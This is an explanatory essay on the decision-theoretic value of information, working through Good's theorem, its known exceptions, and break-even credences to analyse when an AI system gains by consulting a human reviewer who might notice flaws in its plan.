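# Value of information and when an AI should consult humans who might see what it misses

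## The question and the tools needed to answer it

In decision theory, the value of information is how much a decision-maker can expect a choice to improve if they first learn the answer to some question. The mathematics was developed between the 1920s and the 1960s for bets, experiments and statistical samples. It applies just as well to an AI system that is about to act and could first ask a person whether it has overlooked something.

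An AI can, without contradicting itself, accept that people sometimes notice what it misses and still never ask anyone. Whether to ask depends not only on how likely people are to notice something it missed, but also on other factors, above all what their answer could change and what it would take to get it. People do sometimes see what present systems miss. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that small human panels were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 safety-related test items, while the AI was right and the panels wrong on 15.5%.

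### Crediting, consulting and deferring

Suppose an AI has drawn up a plan that it thinks is very probably sound, and a human is available to review it. The AI may have some *credence* that the reviewer would see a flaw it has missed. A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability, and it doesn't commit the AI to any particular act. The AI may go further and *consult* the reviewer, which means hearing the answer and then choosing freely. Or it may *defer*, which means letting the answer settle the choice, whatever the AI then believes.

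Consulting and deferring look the same when the AI ends up following the advice, but they differ when the advice doesn't persuade it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a hotel-booking assistant that is quite confident its user wants the room but hears her over a noisy channel, where a "yes" can come through as a "no". If it hears "no", an assistant that defers drops the booking, while one that consults can weigh the apparent refusal against the chance that it misheard.

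Philosophers make a similar distinction about advice that machines give to people. According to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a person should treat an AI's output as a "contributory reason", one consideration to weigh with the rest, and not as a replacement for judgment. When an AI consults a reviewer, the reviewer's opinion is a contributory reason in this sense, but the AI needs a separate justification to defer to the reviewer and let that opinion replace its own judgment.

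### Perceptual and logical insight

Human insight here means a person's ability in a given case to perceive evidence or make an inference that the AI cannot. Let *p* be the AI's credence that the person has this ability.

The insight is perceptual when the reviewer has evidence that the AI lacks. For example, the reviewer may have seen this morning that a road in the plan is closed. The insight is logical when the AI has all the relevant facts but misses a consequence of them. For example, the reviewer may notice that step four of the plan makes step nine impossible.

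Researchers who study human-AI teams make much the same distinction. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describe an earlier account in which people and AI systems make different errors because of two asymmetries, one of information and one of capability. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, mention a physician who knows things about a patient that the structured health records leave out, which is perceptual insight. They distinguish this from the case of an agent that has the information but hasn't fully used it in its judgment. This second case is broader than logical insight, since an agent may neglect a fact it could have used.

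Even as AI systems improve, humans may still have logical insights that the systems lack. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that, under their strict definitions, if a system never makes a false claim and people assume it never does, it must fail on some problems that a human can easily and provably solve.

Logical insight fits awkwardly into probability theory. A perfectly coherent reasoner gives every logical truth a credence of 1, so it learns nothing new when someone points out what follows from what it already knows. Real systems have limited time and fall short of that ideal. One way around this is to treat the reviewer's answer, "flawed" or "sound", as an event the AI cannot predict with certainty, and to work out the probability of a flaw given each answer. The calculation then has the same form whether the reviewer's answer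 comes from observation or from reasoning.

### Updating and choosing

An AI that hears an answer has to revise its credences. The standard rule, *conditionalization*, is to adopt the credences it already held conditional on what it has now learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into steps. The AI first sets its credence to zero in every possibility that the evidence rules out. It then multiplies its credences in the surviving possibilities by a common factor, so that they again sum to 1. Finally, it recomputes its credence in any proposition by adding up its credences in the possibilities where that proposition is true.

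*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) quotes an example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published in 1931. A card from a pack of 52 lies face down, and the probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. An observer then notices a mark on its back and knows that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. The observer rules out the unmarked cards, scales up the probabilities of the marked ones, and arrives at a credence of 1/5. A bystander who has not seen the mark makes no mistake by staying at 3/13.

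Credences guide action through *expected utility*, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the AI's plan has a gain *B* of 10 if it is sound and a loss *L* of 100 if it is flawed. Holding off is a safe default, an option whose outcome is known and acceptable, and its value is 0 whether or not the plan is flawed. The AI's credence in a flaw, *q*, is 2%.

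| | Plan sound (98%) | Plan flawed (2%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | 10 | −100 | 7.8 |
| Hold off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the truth for free, then choose | 10 | 0 | 9.8 |

Carrying out the plan is worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*, which is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100, or 7.8. Holding off is worth 0, so an AI that maximizes expected utility and cannot ask anyone goes ahead. The two options are worth the same when its credence in a flaw is *B*/(*B* + *L*), which is 10/110, or about 9.1%, and it would hold off only if its credence rose above that.

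In the bottom row, the AI finds out whether the plan is sound before it chooses. In 98 cases out of 100 it goes ahead and gains 10. In the other two it holds off, gains nothing and avoids the loss of 100.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information compares choosing after the answer with choosing now. To calculate it, list the answers the reviewer might give. For each one, conditionalize on it and find the expected utility of whichever option is then best. Average these figures, weighting each by the probability of getting that answer, and subtract the expected utility of the best option as things stand:

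*V* = Σₑ P(*e*) · maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) − maxₐ EU(*a*)

Here *e* ranges over the possible answers and *a* over the available acts. P(*e*) is the AI's present credence that it will hear *e*, and EU(*a* | *e*) is the expected utility of *a* after the AI hears *e*. Guo and colleagues use the same difference to define a signal's value to a decision-maker who uses it optimally. They also note that no single signal is worth more than all the available signals together.

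In the example, a reviewer who always knew and told the truth would raise the AI's expected utility from 7.8 to 9.8. Given the AI's current credences and pay-offs, this gain of 2 is the most that any answer about the plan's soundness can be worth to it, whether the answer comes from one reviewer or a panel. The gain equals *qL*, the 2% chance of a flaw multiplied by the loss of 100, because the AI would otherwise have gone ahead and the only benefit of knowing the truth is avoiding that loss.

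An imperfect answer is worth less than a perfect one, and may be worth nothing. According to Torsell, evidence brings a strict gain unless the same acts are best after every possible result. An answer can be true and shift the AI's credence a good deal but still have no value, because the AI would have done the same thing anyway.

The formula applies only to consulting, not to deferring. The maximum is inside the sum, so the AI chooses the best act after each answer and can disregard an answer it finds unconvincing. Under deference, the answer determines the act. For example, a reviewer might report a flaw in every plan, good or bad. If the AI consults this reviewer, it learns nothing, goes ahead and still expects 7.8. If it defers, it holds off every time, and its expected utility falls to 0.

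*V* leaves out the *query cost*, written *c*, which is everything the AI gives up by asking, including fees, delay and the reviewer's attention. Subtracting *c* from *V*, with both in the same units, gives the net value of asking, *V* − *c*. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two measures of the value of information: the rise in expected utility, and the buying price, which is the most one should pay to hear the answer. The two are equal when *c* is measured in utility and subtracted from the utility of the result, so the largest query cost the AI should accept is *V*.

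An expected-utility maximizer must then ask when the net value is positive, should not ask when it is negative, and may do either when it is exactly zero. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that *V* itself is never negative for an ideal reasoner, so such a reasoner may always ask a question when asking has no downside.

### Why zero is hard to defend

An AI could try to settle whether to consult the reviewer by setting *p* to exactly zero. If the reviewer certainly has no insight, the answer is noise, *V* is zero, and any downside to asking is a reason not to ask. But conditionalization updates credences by multiplying them, so no evidence can ever raise a credence of zero.

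Suppose an AI starts with a credence of one in a million that a reviewer can spot a particular kind of flaw. It then sees six independent results, each ten times as likely if the reviewer has this ability as if not. Its odds grow by a factor of a million, so its credence rises to about one half. An AI that starts with a credence of zero stays there however many such results it sees, and has to attribute them all to luck. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis's remark that such reasoners would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

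Earman's *Believing the Unbelievable* examines proposals to repair the updating rule instead, so that a reasoner could recover after assigning a hypothesis zero probability, and finds that they help only temporarily.

A separate argument, which Greco takes from David Christensen, starts from fallibility. Someone who has never made a mistake in balancing a checkbook still isn't entitled to be certain that such mistakes are impossible, and so can't be certain of not having made one. The same is true of an AI that has checked its plan. This shows only that the AI should allow for an error of its own, while *p* also requires that a person could notice the error. An AI might admit that it could be wrong but deny that a person could notice. However, its view of what people can notice comes from the same fallible reasoning, so it shouldn't be absolutely certain of that either.

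The general principle behind these arguments is *regularity*, the norm that no logically consistent proposition should get a credence of zero. It is controversial, and one well-known counterexample involves an agent that spreads its credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from 0 to 1. Each exact value, including perfect fairness, then gets zero, yet the agent does not seem irrational. Even if this counterexample succeeds, it does not apply to human insight, because "This reviewer would see a flaw that I have missed" is not one of infinitely many equally likely possibilities.

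Greco himself has a different and better objection to regularity. A reasoner with limited resources cannot consider every coherent hypothesis. A poker player considers the 52 standard cards and ignores the possibility that an opponent holds a card not found in any ordinary pack, which amounts to giving that possibility zero probability. By the same reasoning, an AI that makes thousands of small decisions an hour may reasonably use a model that leaves out human insight entirely. For Greco, being open-minded means being ready to revise the model when something turns up that it cannot accommodate.

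This fairly explains why a zero probability can be a harmless simplification. It doesn't justify the zero for an AI that has considered whether people might see what it misses and concluded that they certainly cannot, because the hypothesis is then in its model and needs an explicit probability. Nor does it justify an AI keeping its zero as human corrections accumulate.

### Why a positive credence does not settle whether to ask

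So *p* should be above zero, but that alone doesn't settle whether the AI should ask. Suppose hearing "flawed" from a reviewer would raise the AI's credence in a flaw from 2% to 5%, and hearing "sound" would lower it slightly. After a warning, the plan is still worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, which is better than holding off, so the AI goes ahead whatever it hears. *V* is therefore zero even though *p* is not, which makes asking optional at best and a mistake if it causes any delay or other loss.

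High credence in the reviewer's reliability does not settle whether the AI should ask, either. Suppose the AI is certain that the reviewer will recognize any flaw and will never report one that isn't there. The reviewer's answer is then worth the full 2. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, the net value is 1.5 and the AI must ask. If asking causes a delay that lowers the payoff by 3, the net value is −1 and the AI should go ahead without asking.

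## Why free advice cannot hurt an ideal reasoner, and where that fails

Good's theorem states that *V* is never negative for an ideal reasoner, so free advice cannot lower the expected utility of such a reasoner's choice. The proof is short, but it relies on assumptions that some arguably rational agents do not meet.

### The proof

Suppose a careful reviewer reports a flaw in 90% of flawed plans and in 10% of sound ones. Of 1,000 plans like the AI's, 20 are flawed and 980 are sound, so the reviewer flags 18 flawed plans and 98 sound ones. The table gives the total utility of each act over the 1,000 plans, split by the reviewer's answer.

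| | Answer "flawed" (116 plans) | Answer "sound" (884 plans) | All 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | 98 × 10 − 18 × 100 = −820 | 882 × 10 − 2 × 100 = 8,620 | 7,800 |
| Hold off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better act for each answer | 0 | 8,620 | 8,620 |

An AI that chooses now must pick one act for both columns. The better act is to carry out the plan, which is worth 7,800, or 7.8 per plan as before. An AI that hears the answer first can pick the better entry in each column, which raises the total to 8,620, or 8.62 per plan. *V* is the difference per plan, 0.82. As Bradley and Steele put it in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016), the average of the maximums is always at least as high as the maximum average.

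The same reasoning works for any finite number of acts, answers and hypotheses. Let U(*a*, *h*) be the utility of act *a* if hypothesis *h* is true, and define

*f*(*a*, *e*) = Σₕ P(*h*) P(*e* | *h*) U(*a*, *h*)

Each *f*(*a*, *e*) corresponds to one cell of the table. It is the part of act *a*'s expected utility that comes from cases where the answer is *e*.

1. Exactly one answer will come, so the cells in a row add up to the act's present expected utility: Σₑ *f*(*a*, *e*) = EU(*a*).
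2. P(*h*) P(*e* | *h*) equals P(*e*) P(*h* | *e*), and an AI that conditionalizes will have credence P(*h* | *e*) in *h* once it hears *e*. So *f*(*a*, *e*) = P(*e*) · EU(*a* | *e*), and the act with the largest entry in a column is the one the AI will choose after that answer.
3. Let *a*\* be the best act at present. The largest entry in each column is at least as large as the entry for *a*\*: maxₐ *f*(*a*, *e*) ≥ *f*(*a*\*, *e*).
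4. Adding up the columns gives Σₑ maxₐ *f*(*a*, *e*) ≥ Σₑ *f*(*a*\*, *e*) = EU(*a*\*).

The left-hand side is the expected utility of hearing the answer before choosing, and the right-hand side is the expected utility of choosing now. *V* is the left-hand side minus the right, so it cannot be negative.

Good published this argument in a three-page note in 1967, but others had reached the result before him. Torsell traces a version to Hosiasson's 1931 paper, in which a bettor facing a series of gambles expects to gain at least as much in total with more information as with less. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in January 1930, left a two-page note with a similar proof, which Brian Skyrms found in the Ramsey archives in 1986. The statistician L. J. Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954. He thought it almost obvious, because "the person is free to ignore the observation".

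### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem permits asking but does not require it, because *V* can be zero.

An over-cautious reviewer flags 90% of flawed plans, as the careful reviewer does, but also flags 25% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 plans, this reviewer flags 18 flawed ones and 245 sound ones. Carrying out all 263 is worth 2,450 − 1,800, or 650, which is better than holding off. The AI therefore goes ahead whatever the over-cautious reviewer reports, and *V* is zero. A designer cannot get an AI that always asks from Good's theorem alone.

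The theorem also applies to expected results, not to each actual result. The careful reviewer's advice leads the AI to abandon 98 sound plans in every 1,000, giving up gains of 980 to avoid losses of 1,800 on flawed ones. In each of those 98 cases, the AI would have done better without the advice, but it could not have known that when it asked.

### What the proof assumes

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls it "clearly false" that an informed decision always has at least as much expected utility as an uninformed one. He is right if the claim carries no conditions. The proof needs all of these:

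- Asking is free.
- Asking changes the AI's credences and nothing else. The same acts remain available, with the same outcomes. Bradley and Steele give the example of a friend who offers to reveal the end of the novel one is reading, where knowing the ending spoils the book. Neth points out that an assistant's question might even change what its user wants.
- The act the AI chooses has no bearing on which hypothesis is true.
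- The possible answers form a *partition*. Exactly one of them will come, and the AI learns which.
- The AI has a single precise credence in each proposition, maximizes expected utility, and is certain that it will conditionalize on the answer. An agent with doubts on this last point can be rationally required to refuse free information, as Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues.

The partition condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose a machine has a fault in part A, B or C, each with probability 1/3. Replacing B gains 3 if the fault is there and loses 2 if it is not, so its expected utility is −1/3, and an AI with no further information leaves B alone. A reviewer then names parts that are working: C if the fault is in A, A if the fault is in C, and both A and C if the fault is in B.

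An AI that hears "C is in order" and conditionalizes on just that fact raises its credence in B to 1/2 and replaces B. It does the same on hearing "A is in order", and it also replaces B on hearing both. Since it always replaces B, asking lowers its expected utility from 0 to −1/3. Its mistake is to treat "C is in order" as everything it learned, when it also learned that the reviewer did not add "and so is A", which proves that the fault is in A. If the AI conditionalizes on the whole answer, the answers form a partition, and asking is worth 1.

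### When other people react

Information can also do harm when other people know that someone has it. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler retells the economist George Akerlof's example of the used-car market. A dealer knows which cars are bad, and buyers know that the dealer knows. They may not buy at all for fear of paying a good price for a bad car, and the dealer then loses the sale because of that knowledge. Warranties can repair such a market by sharing what the dealer knows, but the market would also recover if the dealer knew as little as the buyers.

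Wheeler also gives a numerical example of the effect, a game by Martin Osborne with two players and two equally likely states of the world. Player 2 has one safe move and two risky ones. If Player 1 cooperates, the safe move gives each player a payoff of 2. Each risky move gives Player 2 a payoff of 3 in one state and 0 in the other, and gives a cooperating Player 1 nothing in either state. Player 1 can instead opt out for a guaranteed payoff of 1.

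When neither player knows the state, a risky move gives Player 2 only 1.5 on average, so Player 2 makes the safe move, Player 1 cooperates, and each gets 2. Suppose instead that Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows this. Player 2 would then always make whichever risky move pays, so Player 1 opts out. Player 2 ends up with at most 1.5, so refusing the information is rational.

The AI in the running example could face the same problem. If its plan needs a trading partner who withdraws on learning that the AI took private advice, asking makes the plan impossible and lowers the AI's expected utility from 7.8 to 0, however good the advice. These cases don't refute the theorem, because asking has changed which acts are available or what they lead to. The harm comes from the other party's reaction to the asking, so an AI that could consult in secret, or that deals with nobody who cares,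 would avoid this harm.

### Agents that give extra weight to the worst case

Other failures arise even when nobody reacts, because the agent follows a different rule for choosing. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends *risk-weighted expected utility*, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. It equals the utility of the worst outcome plus, for each better outcome in turn, the improvement in utility over the one before multiplied by *w*(*x*), where *x* is the probability of doing at least that well. If *w*(*x*) = *x*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *w*(*x*) is smaller than *x*, for example *x*², possible improvements count for less and the worst case counts for more.

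For an AI that uses *x*² and has the plan from the running example, going ahead without asking is worth −100 + 0.98² × 110, or about 5.64. The careful reviewer's advice raises this to 7.38. The gain of 1.74 is more than twice what the same advice is worth to an expected-utility maximizer, so caution about risk is often a reason to ask.

With the over-cautious reviewer, the result reverses. A warning from this reviewer raises the credence in a flaw to 18/263, or 6.8%. That is below the 9.1% threshold at which an expected-utility maximizer would hold off, but above the risk-avoidant AI's threshold of about 4.7%. If the risk-avoidant AI asks, it expects to hold off in 26.3% of cases, gain 10 in 73.5%, and lose 100 in 0.2%. This prospect is worth −100 + 0.998² × 100 + 0.735² × 10, or about 5.00. Going ahead without asking is worth 5.64, so the AI prefers not to hear free advice.

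In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) relay Buchak's explanation of why free evidence can be bad for some agents. Evidence that could change what an agent does almost always carries some risk of misleading it. For example, a warning might turn the agent away from a sound plan. The chance that the evidence will help always makes up for this risk if the agent maximizes expected utility, but it may not if the agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

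The case for such a theory begins with choices that many people find reasonable. In a lottery with 100 tickets, many would take a sure $1,000 over a gamble in which ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 11 pay $2,000 and the rest pay $1,000. If tickets 12 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble, preferring a 10% chance of $2,000 to an 11% chance of $1,000. Expected utility theory forbids this combination, known as the *Allais preferences*, because the change affects only tickets on which the two options pay the same. Campbell-Moore and Salow explain that no theory permitting these preferences can keep Good's result. If the ticket is one of the first 11, the two choices are identical, so someone who learns this must reverse their original preference in one of them, and before making that choice they would rather not know whether the ticket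 is one of the first 11.

One reply is to change how the agent plans. The calculation above assumes that the AI predicts its later choice and takes it as given, which decision theorists call *sophisticated choice*. A *resolute* agent chooses a whole plan in advance and sticks to it. It could plan to ask the over-cautious reviewer and go ahead regardless, and asking would then do no harm. Campbell-Moore and Salow regard this as a somewhat trivial way to save the result. It also requires the AI to carry out a plan that, by its own rule, it should abandon when the time comes to act.

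Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs reject Buchak's theory itself, arguing that only expected-utility maximizers are rational. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that their arguments fail. Until this dispute is settled, Good's theorem cannot show that every rational agent welcomes free advice.

### Agents without precise credences

When an agent's evidence doesn't support one exact credence, some philosophers represent its opinion by a set of probability functions, one for each view the evidence leaves open. Joseph Kadane and colleagues showed in 2008 that such agents may in effect accept a loss to avoid free evidence, and Grünwald and Halpern reached a similar conclusion in *When Ignorance is Bliss*.

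Bradley and Steele use two urns, X and Y, to explain the problem. Each urn holds ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. The probability of black is exactly 1/2 however the marbles are divided, so the bet is worth 1.

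Suppose the agent can first learn which urn the coin picked. If it is X, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because X might hold no black marbles or all ten, and the same is true of Y. Whichever urn it is, the agent's credence goes from precise to wholly imprecise, an effect known as *dilation*. If the agent follows *gamma-maximin*, the rule that picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility, it will then refuse the bet, because the bet's minimum expected utility is −1. So the agent expects 1 if it stays ignorant and 0 if it learns, and would give up anything less than 1 to avoid finding out.

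The same can happen to the AI with its plan. Suppose the AI's credence in a flaw is exactly 2%, and the reviewer answers with one of ten equally likely code numbers whose meanings the AI doesn't know. For all it knows, every flawed plan gets the code it is about to hear, so that code could mean a 20% chance of a flaw. Whichever code it hears, its credence spreads to the whole range from 0 to 20%. At 20% the plan is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12, so under gamma-maximin the AI holds off and gets 0. If it hadn't asked, it would have gone ahead with an expected value of 7.8.

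Wheeler uses a dilation example to argue that Good's principle applies less widely than many decision theorists think, even when no other players are involved. How much the example proves depends on the choice rule. Bradley and Steele note that gamma-maximin can be criticized on other grounds, and they prefer a more permissive rule that excludes an option only if some alternative is better according to every probability function in the set. Under this rule, the AI may go ahead or hold off after hearing a code, since neither act is better according to every function. Before asking, it cannot tell which it will do, so it may ask or not. Bradley and Steele prove that agents who follow this rule are never required to avoid free evidence, though they are sometimes permitted to.

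They also explain why an imprecise agent cannot simply apply Good's theorem to each of its probability functions separately. They picture the set of functions as a committee whose members each have precise credences. Each member would want to learn which urn it is if that member alone controlled the later bet. But the committee will decide the bet together, so a member who expects it to choose badly may reasonably vote against learning which urn it is.

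Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, offers a different defence. An agent can value evidence by being unwilling to pay to avoid it, but also by trusting the opinions it would have if it were better informed. Molinari calls a gamble desirable for an agent if every probability function in the agent's set gives the gamble a positive expected value. To trust its better-informed self, the agent must find a gamble desirable on the supposition that the informed self would. Molinari proves that imprecise agents always do, provided the possible answers form a partition and no function in the set gives any possibility zero probability. Supposing that the informed self finds the gamble desirable amounts to supposing that the agent has received one of the answers that make it desirable. The gamble is desirable given each of those answers, so it is desirable given that the agent has received one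 of them.

Molinari restates the result with a sealed box. The box contains whichever of two options the informed self definitely prefers, or a fixed default if it has no definite preference. An agent that trusts its informed self rates the box at least as highly as the default. In the code-number example, the informed AI never definitely prefers to hold off, because its range for the chance of a flaw reaches down to 0. If the default is to carry out the plan, the box always contains the plan. The AI can therefore trust its informed self completely and still lose by asking, because under gamma-maximin that self holds off when it is undecided.

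Imprecise agents do value evidence in this sense, but this doesn't make Good's theorem hold for them. Molinari accepts that they may still pay to avoid free evidence, and the sealed-box version covers only choices between two options.

Neth points out that these exceptions matter for AI design because people may want AI systems that guard against worst cases, or that admit when they lack the evidence for a precise probability. Neither kind of system is guaranteed to accept free information. A referee suggested that developers could avoid such designs if they are dangerous. Neth grants that this is reasonable but considers it a significant drawback, because many people are themselves sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want AI systems to reflect that.

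### Whether failing to ask is an epistemic fault

Good's theorem shows that an agent's own goals give it a reason to gather evidence. Good offered it as the answer to a puzzle about belief from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had imagined someone considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many more. If probability is a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis, both figures are correct, and the puzzle is why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good's answer was that acting on that figure has at least as much expected utility as acting on the other.

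One might object that Ayer was asking about evidence a person already has, while the theorem is about collecting more. Good replied that looking up one's own records is also an observation, and worth making if it is nearly free. Bradley and Steele think this conflates two maxims. They see basing one's beliefs on all the evidence one has as part of setting up a Bayesian model, and seeking free new evidence as a consequence of Bayesian decision theory. That makes failing to ask a practical fault, a poor way of pursuing one's goals. An ideal reasoner that doesn't ask the over-cautious reviewer commits no such fault, because the answer would not have changed what it did.

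Buchak has defended the idea that there is also an epistemic duty. According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, she suggested in 2010 that avoiding evidence can serve an agent's goals and still be epistemically irrational. A theorem Graham Oddie published in 1997 supports such a duty for risk-neutral agents. On any suitable measure of accuracy, free evidence that bears on a proposition raises the expected accuracy of one's credence in it. One common measure is the squared distance between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. At a credence of 2%, the AI's expected squared error about the flaw is 0.0196. Asking the over-cautious reviewer lowers it to 0.0188, even though the answer has no practical value.

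Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that Buchak cannot combine this duty with her theory of risk. If an agent may rationally give extra weight to bad outcomes when it pursues money, they see no reason why it should ignore risk when it pursues accuracy. They prove that, given a mild smoothness condition, avoiding free evidence can have the higher risk-weighted expected accuracy under any risk-avoidant weighting. With *w*(*x*) = *x*², this happens when an agent has a credence of 0.65 that the evidence would move to 0.7 or 0.6. They leave open whether to give up this kind of risk-avoidance or to accept that avoiding evidence can be epistemically commendable.

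Their argument leaves Oddie's result intact for an AI that maximizes expected utility with precise credences. But greater accuracy is more valuable on some subjects than on others. Campbell-Moore and Salow observe that investigating ambitious scientific theories is better than counting blades of grass. An epistemic duty to ask would therefore also need an account of which questions matter. For an AI about to act, the natural candidates are the questions whose answers could change what it does.

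## What a small credence is worth: advice taken on trust and advice that can be checked

Whether an answer can change what the AI does depends partly on how much the AI trusts the person who gives it. The AI knew the error rates of the careful reviewer and the over-cautious one, but it usually knows less than that. It may think there is only a small chance, *p*, that a reviewer can see what it has missed. Her answer may be worth nothing or well worth seeking, depending largely on whether the AI has to take it on trust or can check it.

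### A reviewer who may have no insight

Suppose the AI has credence *p* that the reviewer has insight into its plan, in which case she reports the truth about it. Otherwise, she reports a flaw at a fixed false-alarm rate *r* of 0.1, whether or not the plan has one. Bovens and Hartmann use the same model for scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. Their instrument is either fully reliable or "no better than a randomizer", and the scientist doesn't know which.

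Real people do not answer at random. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, grant this but defend the model as a minimal one for someone who knows little about how a source arrives at its reports. The model can also represent partial reliability as a mixture of the two extremes. For example, the careful reviewer, who flags 90% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones, is equivalent to a reviewer with *p* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.5. The model leaves out people who are systematically wrong or who lie. Merdes and colleagues compare it with a model by Olsson that allows for such sources.

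If *p* = 10%, the reviewer has insight into 1,000 of every 10,000 plans like the AI's. Twenty of these are flawed, and she reports all 20. She has no insight into the other 9,000 and flags a tenth of them, 18 flawed and 882 sound. Of her 920 warnings, 38 are about flawed plans, so hearing one raises the AI's credence in a flaw from 2% to 4.1%.

The same warning lowers the AI's credence in her insight from 10% to 2.2%, because only 20 of the 920 warnings come from insight. Merdes and colleagues describe Anna, who sees an acquaintance claim online that vaccination causes autism. Anna thinks this unlikely, so it seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less. If she had thought highly of the acquaintance, she should also give the claim more credence. An AI that is 98% sure of its plan is in a similar position when a reviewer calls the plan flawed. Flaws are rare and false alarms are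 fairly common, so the warning is probably a false alarm.

More warnings from the same person may not help. Bovens and Hartmann show that when one instrument confirms two different consequences of a hypothesis, the second confirmation can make the hypothesis less probable. The effect is most widespread when the instrument is probably unreliable, an unreliable instrument would often give positive reports, and the consequences being tested would be unlikely even if the hypothesis were true. A scientist then takes the repeated positive reports as a sign that the instrument always gives them. A reviewer who objects to every step of a plan can lose credibility in the same way.

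### The break-even credence

We can find how large *p* must be for a warning to change what the AI does by comparing an AI that ignores the reviewer's warnings with one that holds off when warned.

1. With probability *pq*, she has insight and the plan is flawed. Heeding the warning avoids a loss of *L*, which adds *pqL* to expected utility.
2. With probability (1 − *p*)*r*, she has no insight and reports a flaw anyway. Her report carries no information, so the plan is still worth what it was worth before, (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*. Heeding the warning gives that up.
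3. In all other cases she gives no warning, and both AIs go ahead.

Heeding is better when the gain in step 1 is larger than the loss in step 2. Rearranged, this gives the break-even odds:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *r* [(1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*] / *qL*

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 7.8 / 2, or 0.39. Odds of 0.39 correspond to a probability of 0.39/1.39, so *p* must exceed about 28%. Above that level, the answer is worth 2*p* − 0.78(1 − *p*), or 2.78*p* − 0.78. This rises from zero at the break-even credence to 2 when *p* is 1.

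If the AI thinks there is less than a 28% chance that the reviewer sees what it missed, her answer has zero value, because the AI would go ahead whatever she said. So even at 25%, the AI can rationally choose not to ask her.

The break-even credence *p* depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. It is 3.8% if a reviewer without insight reports a flaw in 1% of plans, and about 80% if she reports one in every plan.

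The break-even credence also depends on the size of the possible loss. With *L* = 400 and everything else unchanged, the plan is worth 9.8 − 8, or 1.8. The break-even odds are 0.1 × 1.8 / 8, or 0.0225, so the break-even credence falls to about 2.2%. It falls this far because a correct warning now saves four times as much, and the AI gives up a less valuable plan if the warning is a false alarm.

The break-even credence is lowest when the AI's choice is close. At *L* = 490 the AI is indifferent between going ahead and holding off, and the break-even credence is zero. It rises again for larger losses. At *L* = 1,000 the AI holds off by default, so only the answer "sound" can change its choice. The AI needs a *p* of about 48% before it would go ahead on that answer.

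Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to order a test. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes the *therapeutic threshold*, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced in 1975: the probability of disease at which a doctor with no further tests available is indifferent between treating and not treating. The AI's counterpart is the 9.1% credence in a flaw at which it would switch from going ahead to holding off. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, Pauker and Kassirer later added two thresholds for cases where an imperfect test is available. The doctor should rule out the disease without testing below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the upper one.

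The AI has a similar pair of thresholds for each reviewer. With the original pay-offs and *r* = 0.1, an answer from a reviewer with *p* = 50% has some value whenever the AI's credence in a flaw is between 0.9% and 17%. For a reviewer with *p* = 10%, the range is 4.5% to 10%. The AI's credence is 2%, so only the first reviewer's answer has any value.

### Why the first bit of information can be worth nothing

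The flat stretch below 28% is an instance of a more general result. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. If θ measures the amount of information and *V*(θ) is its value, then *V*(θ)/θ goes to zero as θ does. So if information is useful in larger amounts, its value must show increasing returns over some range.

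*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the theorem and gives the example of a firm unsure of the demand for its product. Here θ could be the hours the firm spends on market research. If each hour has a cost and the first few minutes have no marginal value, the firm should do either no research or a substantial amount.

Radner and Stiglitz assumed a finite number of possible states of the world and a finite number of possible answers. They also needed two further conditions:

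- The probability of each answer, in each state of the world, varies smoothly with θ near zero.
- The agent has a best policy that varies continuously near θ = 0. As the information fades, its choice after every answer approaches the one act it would choose with no information.

The value then vanishes because increasing θ slightly from 0 has two effects, and neither adds anything to first order. It shifts the agent's choices a little, but the agent was already choosing the best act, so a small shift brings no first-order gain. It also shifts the probabilities of the answers, but at θ = 0 every answer leads to the same act, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so an increase in one is offset by decreases in others.

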